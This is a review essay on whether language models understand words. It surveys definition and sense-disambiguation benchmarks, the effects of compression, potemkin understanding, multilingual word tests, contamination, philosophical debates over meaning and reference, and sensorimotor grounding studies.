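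Definitions reveal more, but the scores depend heavily on how the answers are marked. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 small and medium-sized models to define 429 rare English words, such as *pusillanimous* and *recondite*, in one sentence. When a definition had to contain one specific synonym to count as correct, the models scored between 0.19 and 0.46. When other forms of that synonym also counted, such as *exhaustion* for *exhausted*, they scored between 0.27 and 0.56. With about seven accepted synonyms or phrases per word, they scored between 0.62 and 0.94.

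Even the most generous of these keys was too strict. Singh and colleagues had another language model mark all 98,409 definitions in the study, without telling it which model had written them, and its marks were 10.1 points higher on average. A person who checked 65 of the definitions against three dictionaries agreed with its marks on 62. A low score on a definition test may therefore be due more to a strict answer key than to the model's poor knowledge of words.

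Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *SemBench*, don't use an answer key. Their test needs only a dictionary and a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. For a word with several senses, such as *bank*, the steps are:

1. Pick one sense at random, for example the side of a river, and show the model its definition.
2. Have the model write a sentence that uses the word in that sense.
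3. Show the model only the new sentence and have it write a definition of the word as used there.
4. Compute how similar this definition is to the original one and to the definition of another sense, such as the financial institution.
5. Count the answer as correct if the original definition is the closer one.

Random guessing gets half of these right. A simpler version skips step 2 and uses the dictionary's own example sentence. Zubillaga and colleagues tested 12 open models on 1,000 English items, and made the test harder by choosing a wrong sense that was more similar to the right one.

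| Model | Very different senses | Very similar senses | Very similar senses, dictionary's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.5% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.5% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.9% | 91.3% | 86.7% |

The best models do better with their own example sentences than with the dictionary's. Zubillaga and colleagues suggest that the models' sentences contain richer clues. That is plausible, but it also shows a weakness of the test, because a model could write *He sat on the bank, the sloping land beside the river*, which uses the word correctly but gives away the definition. The test also scores using a word and defining it together, so it can't show which step caused a failure.

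The validation is also less independent than it looks. Zubillaga and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with one from Word-in-Context, an established test in which a model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The rank correlation in English was 0.93. But instead of asking the models for that decision, they had each model define the word in both sentences, and counted the senses as the same if the encoder gave the two definitions a similarity above 0.5. Both rankings therefore depend on how well the models write definitions and on the same encoder, so they would probably agree even if the encoder were biased towards some models' style.

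### Defining a word and using it

Singh and colleagues wanted to know what compression does to word knowledge. People who run a model on their own computer usually download a compressed copy, in which each parameter takes fewer bits. The strongest compression in the study stores parameters in about 2.6 bits on average, instead of 16. Alongside the definitions, they asked for three sentences on a given topic that included the rare word. These are the shares of successes for some of the models:

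| Model | Includes the word, original | Includes the word, compressed | Defines the word, original | Defines the word, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Compression reduced the share of correct definitions by 20 to 67 percent of its original value in the eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Most larger models lost no more than 14 percent. Of the rest, one lost 43 percent, and the compressed copies of three, including Qwen2.5 3B, stopped working.

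The difficulty of defining words doesn't fully explain the loss, because all eight small models lost more on the rare words than on a control list of 100 common words. The difference was statistically significant for six of them. The smallest model, compressed slightly less, lost 47 percent of its rare definitions and 3 percent of its common ones. Perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, tended to rise with the damage but didn't indicate how many definitions a model had lost. It rose by 47.6 percent in a model that lost 43.6 percent of its definitions, and by 44.7 percent in one that lost only 3.6 percent.

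The sentence-writing half of the comparison is weaker, because the prompt contained the rare word and a sentence counted as a success if the word appeared in it, whether or not it made sense. The compressed Granite model no longer recognised *dirge*, a mournful song, as an English word, but its sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe" counted as a success. The study therefore shows that small compressed models can still copy a word whose meaning they have lost, but not that they can use a word correctly without being able to define it. Singh and colleagues also didn't probe the vectors, which may still hold part of a meaning missing from the answers.

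Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, did test whether models could apply what they had defined. They start from the question of why a short exam works for people. Suppose that a person's grasp of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid (1) or not (0), and that *f*\* is the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, which form a set F<sub>h</sub>. An exam can therefore use a small set of questions *S*, called a keystone, such that

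if *f* is in F<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus, so either task exposes the mistake. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, and then it can pass such a test even though its interpretation, *f*, differs from the correct one, *f*\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

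"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example of their own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly.

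| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for judging examples so that random guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models judged about 28 percent of the examples wrongly. The other two columns are plain error rates.

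The results show that defining these concepts is much easier for models than applying them, but the claim that this isn't true of people needs more support. The pupil in George Miller's story who looked up *chaste* had the right definition and still misapplied the word. Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute, such as the one for psychological biases, where experts judged whether each of 40 posts from an internet forum showed a given bias. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to show whether a model that defines a concept correctly applies it any better than one that doesn't.

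GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When it checked the word, it recognised the mistake. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake would normally be able to choose a word that rhymed.

All seven models are now far behind the best ones, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Step-by-step reasoning gave DeepSeek-R1 no consistent advantage. It was the best of the seven at judging examples, about average at producing them, and tied for worst at editing them. Models still showed a related inconsistency in 2026. In the study by Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, they often contradicted themselves when they saw the same two definitions in the opposite order. But they had to answer without reasoning, and the test didn't ask them to define anything.

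### Word knowledge outside English

Nearly all the tests so far use English, the language that models have read most. ChiKhaPo's simplest test asks a model to translate single words into or out of English, using existing word lists for 2,746 languages. Chang and Bafna treat translation into English as a sign of understanding a word and translation out of English as a sign of being able to produce it. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest average of the six models in both directions:

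| Language family | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European (such as Spanish and Hindi) | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| Turkic (such as Turkish) | 22.1% | 9.0% |
| Afro-Asiatic (such as Arabic and Hausa) | 15.2% | 3.4% |
| Austronesian (such as Malay) | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Atlantic-Congo (such as Swahili) | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| All languages | 14.0% | 3.6% |

Part of the gap between the two directions comes from the scoring, which accepted synonyms only in English because the other languages have no suitable synonym database. A hand check of 283 answers found that the program had wrongly accepted 2.5 percent of them, so the lowest scores, such as an average of 3.6 percent, may include many of these errors. The largest source of word lists is also known to contain errors for many languages. The scores are still informative, because in languages with standard translation tests they correlated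 strongly with how well the models translated whole sentences (0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it).

All six models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the figures don't describe the best current systems. The differences between languages are the more lasting result. Scores rose steeply with the number of Wikipedia articles in a language, then levelled off.

SemBench shows that models with similar scores in English can differ in Basque. Latxa 70B is a version of Llama 3.1 70B with further training on Basque. In English, Latxa scores 92.7 percent and Llama 93.1. In Basque, Latxa scores 73.6 and Llama 65.9, while Qwen3 32B, the best of the 12 models in English, scores 64.6. The Basque percentages are all consistent with a test of 443 items, not the 1,000 that the paper describes. With 443 items, each score would have a typical error of about 2 points, which is too small to explain Latxa's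 lead. Scores on English words are therefore a poor guide to how models compare in a language with much less text.

### Has the model seen the answers?

Word lists and human ratings often stay online for decades, so a model's training data may include them. If a model can define *dirge* because it was trained on dictionaries, the test is still fair, since people learn words from dictionaries too. But a model trained on SimLex-999 could reproduce the published rating for *leave* and *enter* without comparing the two words.

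The most common way to avoid testing models on items they saw in training is to use items newer than the training data. Hu and Levy worried that models might have seen a set of 384 sentences that had been public since 2018, so they added 222 items from American news articles published from 20 to 26 March 2023. They tested OpenAI models whose training data ended by June 2021 and Flan-T5 models, which Google released in 2022. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after each model's training data ended. New items only help for a while, because the next generation of models may be trained on them.

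Mangiaterra and colleagues compared the GPT models' ratings of 687 Italian and English metaphors with people's, and checked whether the human ratings were online by October 2023, when the models' training data ended. For 364 of the metaphors, they came from datasets that weren't. The models matched people best on how understandable 48 English metaphors were, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.79, and those ratings weren't online. For how easily 50 other English metaphors brought a picture to mind, the ratings were online, but the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.56. If the models had relied on memorised ratings, they should have matched people better on the second set. But the two sets measure different qualities, and the second may be harder to judge for a model that learns mostly from text.

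Other studies avoid the problem. Kolling and colleagues collected new human ratings of words in sentences, which no model could have read. Zhuang and colleagues trained their own models on known text, so they could check what those models had seen. Singh and colleagues compared each model with a compressed copy of it. Both had the same training, so a memorised definition could raise the scores but couldn't by itself explain why one did worse than the other.

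Probes need such checks too. Holmes uses well-known public datasets, and Waldis and colleagues accept that some models have probably seen them. They argue that the scores remain valid because instruction tuning trains a model to write good answers and doesn't explicitly shape its vectors. Their own results weaken this argument, since instruction tuning raised the winning rate of Google's UL2 model by 41 percent on word forms, so it can change the vectors a great deal. They suggest testing whether instruction tuning puts information about particular tasks into the vectors, which would also be a way to detect contamination.

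## Would passing every test show that a model understands words?

Imagine a model with a perfect score on every test in the MIT suite. Probes read the part of speech, relations and listed properties of every word from its vectors, its similarity judgements match people's, and it always finds *Wear your shoes* more probable than *Eat your shoes*. To get from these scores to the claim that the model understands *shoes*, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

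1. The model passes every test.
2. A system that passes every test has the relations among words and properties that a competent speaker has.
3. These relations are all there is to the meaning of a word.
4. A system that has a word's meaning understands the word.
5. So the model understands words.

Control tasks, baselines and better answer keys help show whether a model that passes the tests has learned the relations between words. Even if we could be sure it had, people would still disagree about whether those relations are all there is to meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

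### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny that relations among words are enough. They define meaning as a set of pairs,

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where *E* contains the expressions of a language and *I* contains communicative intents, the things people want to get across. One such pair is *Open the window!* and the wish to have a particular window opened. To understand an expression is to get from it to the right intent. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one use to the next, and Bender and Koller hold that this too must connect with something outside language. A model that learns only from text sees one half of each pair, so in their view it has nothing to learn the relation from.

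In their best-known example, two people, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, can only send a compliment that B often used. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer.

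The octopus would probably do well on much of the MIT suite. Bender and Koller allow it to learn that some words occur in similar contexts and can replace one another, but they call semantic similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They propose stricter tests. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on a public website, but never shown what any program does, has to run a program. In another, a model trained on English text and unlabelled photographs has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They admit that these tests are unfair and say that is the point, because the training data lack what the model would need.

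The bear example is the weaker part of the argument. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the problem, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Leading chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers also train chatbots on pictures and human feedback, so this advice doesn't refute it. But we can now learn little from the argument about the systems people use.

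Bender and Koller also concede that a learner would have partial grounding if it could interpret the unit tests in public Java code, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should produce. Ordinary text contains similar pairs, such as *He dropped the glass and it shattered*, which pairs an action with its result. If such sentences count, hardly any real collection of text is form alone.

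### Postage stamps without a picture

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept something close to the claim that relations are all there is to meaning. They point out that people understand *justice*, which names no object, and *aphid-sized accordion*, which names nothing that exists. Even for *postage stamp*, the things it refers to don't seem to fix the meaning, since a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others, such as payment, letter and delivery.

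Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach these relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Experiments have to show whether models have learned the relations, and Piantadosi and Hill think the evidence so far supports a partial yes. In their view, tests like SimLex-999, which Hill helped to build, are therefore the right kind of evidence. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they expect models' grasp of meaning to grow richer by degrees, as people's concept of water did when chemists discovered its composition.

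Conceptual role theories may require more than the tests measure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that these theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. A high cosine similarity between *robin* and *bird* shows neither. The models that called a robin a kind of bird and a bird a kind of robin, depending on the order of the definitions, lacked a relation that these theories count as part of the words' meaning.

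The theory works best for logical words. Someone who knows that *A and B* implies *A* and implies *B* arguably knows what *and* means, even though the word refers to no object. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even *and* has no meaning when a language model outputs it. So some sceptics would not be satisfied even if a model could match words to objects, for example by picking out coconuts.

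### How Luke refers to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that relations among words don't determine what the words refer to, but that a model doesn't need senses to make up for this. In an example they take from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call *water*. The word refers to H₂O here and XYZ there, yet these speakers would get identical scores on every word test.

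On this account, a word's history in a community of speakers fixes what it refers to. Suppose Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano although he knows almost nothing about him. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, the marks don't refer to anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

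A language model learns from text with this kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether that makes it a member of the community. Membership might require an intention to use words as others do, perhaps only the implicit intention a small child has, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. They think most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

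This is a good answer to the objection that text alone can't connect words to things, but it gives less support to the claim that models understand words. Luke refers to Peano, and someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by using the word "elm", but neither understands much about what they are referring to.

### What a psychologist would ask for

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) argue that words point to concepts, which people also use to recognise things, make plans and act. They list five human abilities that a representation of word meaning should support. The tests of word knowledge cover few of these.

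| Ability | Lake and Murphy's example | Do the word tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a scene in view, or understanding the description | *That knife is in the wrong place* | No, the model gets only text |
| Choosing words to fit one's desires, goals or plans | *I am looking for a knife to cut the butter* | No |
| Responding properly to instructions | *Pick up the knife carefully* | Only written tasks, such as defining a word |
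| Making and understanding new combinations | *That's a real apartment dog* | Barely, since most tests use single words or familiar contexts |
| Changing one's beliefs because of what someone says | *Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals* | No, the tests tell the model nothing new |

The MIT suite includes models that learned from pictures, but it tests them without pictures. Lake and Murphy accepted in 2020 that models were fairly good at word similarity, so they would learn little from a perfect score on that test. Word tests can also miss abilities that models have. AI agents, for example, now carry out many instructions, an ability on this list that no word test would reveal.

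### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

If word meaning depends on the body, models should do worst on the properties that people know through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this with two sets of human ratings in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on properties not tied to one sense, such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five body parts. The sensory and motor comparison covered 4,442 words.

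The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. The one change they had to make was to ask how strongly human beings experience things, because asking how strongly the model itself experienced them produced the reply that it had no body.

Xu and colleagues then compared each model with individual people, and the people with one another. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

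| Kind of property | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense (7 properties) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory (6 properties) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor (5 properties) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The gap is probably real, because the models fell short on sensory and motor properties even though a shortfall was harder to detect there. Those comparisons used only 105 pairs of people per sensory property and 196 per motor property, against 22,730 for each of the others. But every success on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, the strongest model tested, so the title is too sweeping for that model. Averaged over people, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm.

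GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly for properties linked to vision. How closely a property is linked to vision explained 70 percent of the differences in improvement between properties, and 26 percent when Gemini was compared with PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on pictures helps. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to separate the causes.

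A low rating score may also be weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings. They calculated how similar each pair of English words was according to the model's ratings and according to people's, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Training on English ratings raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the match on body movements from 0.11 to 0.35.

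Training on ratings did not give the model a sense of touch. The gains transferred between languages and from senses to movements, which suggests that the model already held part of the information and learned to express it on a rating scale. Training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form helped much less, so the task format matters a lot. Anyone who takes the rating gap as evidence of missing experience has to explain why training on more ratings can close most of it.

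### What comes to mind for *justice*

Piantadosi and Hill used *justice* as an example of a word that can have meaning without referring to an object. People still seem to connect such words with experience. When asked about *art*, they may think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models the task, used earlier with people, of listing what comes to mind for abstract words. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each model and category, they correlated, across words, the share of the model's answers in that category with the share of people's answers, then averaged the four correlations. They repeated this with a second study that used other categories, and also had the models rate words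 on dimensions such as emotion and colour.

| Task | Best model | Estimated ceiling for people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the listing task, where GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30. Models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Versions without instruction tuning were somewhat closer to people, so the tuning probably accounts for part of the difference.

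The listing gap is large, but probably smaller than it appears in the table. The 293 nouns are English translations from a German study, and people sorted the original answers while another model sorted the new ones. When two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand, they agreed on only 69 percent of the answers, but using their labels barely changed the scores, so sorting errors can't explain most of the gap.

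The results are better evidence about how models resemble people than about whether they understand words. A lawyer who hears *justice* and thinks of courts and statutes, but never of anger, doesn't misunderstand the word. Models can rate the emotional content of a word when asked, so they evidently have much of the relevant information.

### Ratings that predict a listener's brain

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared people and models. They recorded the magnetic signals from one person's brain while that person told eight stories in Mandarin, and then from the brains of 22 people who listened to recordings of the stories. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten properties, such as movement, time, emotion and whether something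 is alive.

The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, and used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. The score was the gain over a version that had only the sounds of speech:

gain = *R*²(sounds and ratings) − *R*²(sounds alone).

Ratings from people and from every model beat random ratings, by margins that didn't differ significantly. But the models' ratings differed from people's, most on emotion, social content and whether something is alive, and the match on emotion did not improve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

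The equal gains are weak evidence that models represent words as people do. GPT-3.5's ratings were clearly the least like people's, yet they predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as people's ratings did. Because this measure didn't separate the two, it can't show that a model's word knowledge is humanlike. The differences on particular properties are more interesting, but they are based on a single speaker and on ratings of words outside their sentences.

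### Words for things one has never seen

People blind from birth show that a person can know what a word means without having the sense it seems to depend on. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give virtually indistinguishable similarity judgements for words such as *sparkle* and *glimpse*. Blind adults' brains also respond differently to *rainbow*, which names something they can't perceive, than to *freedom*, which names nothing perceptible, so blind adults don't simply treat visual words as abstract ones.

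*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports brain scans of 21 blind and 22 sighted people. A region of the left temporal lobe that prefers verbs to nouns responded about equally in both groups to verbs for light, such as *sparkle*. In both groups, its activity also differed between verbs for light, sound, and actions of the hand and mouth. With groups of this size, the study could have missed small differences.

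This evidence rules out the idea that each word needs its own sensory experience. Zhuang and colleagues concede this in a footnote to their study of models that learn from pictures. Blind people must learn much of what they know about *sparkle* from what others say, which is also the kind of evidence a language model has.

Blind people's knowledge of visual words doesn't show that a system with no senses could learn the same. Blind people touch, hear, move and talk with others who share their surroundings. As *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains, people can use other senses to learn some properties they usually learn by sight, such as size and shape. They can't learn colour this way, but a blind person who has learned that red is a warm colour knows what warmth feels like. A text-only model has no such experience, so its closest human counterpart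 is the imaginary Izzy.

### What would settle it

On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, no test score could decide whether a model's words refer. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and speakers on the two Earths would get the same scores even though some of their words refer to different things. Deciding would require knowing whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. Evidence that the model has, or lacks, a child's implicit intention to use words as others do would help settle that.

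Piantadosi and Hill would look at the relations between a model's internal states. The best evidence for their view would be relations that still hold when the order changes, support inferences and extend to new cases. Models that define a concept and then misapply it, as in the study of potemkin understanding, count against their view. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick similarly argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations, not by thought experiments alone. Lake and Murphy would want to see all five abilities on their list, and would say that a model lacking even one falls far short.

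Bender and Koller's claim is the easiest to refute in principle. To refute it, a system trained only on text would have to answer questions about photographs, or run programs without ever having seen a program's output. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Roma Patel and Pavlick that comes close. Given a few examples linking words to the world, text-trained models could connect the rest of their vocabulary to it. Bender and Koller could reply that the examples supplied the grounding. That is true, but the number of examples matters. If a text-trained model needs five labelled colours to place fifty others correctly, and an untrained one needs nearly all of them, then the text-trained model had already learned how colours relate, and the five labels only had to connect those relations to the world.
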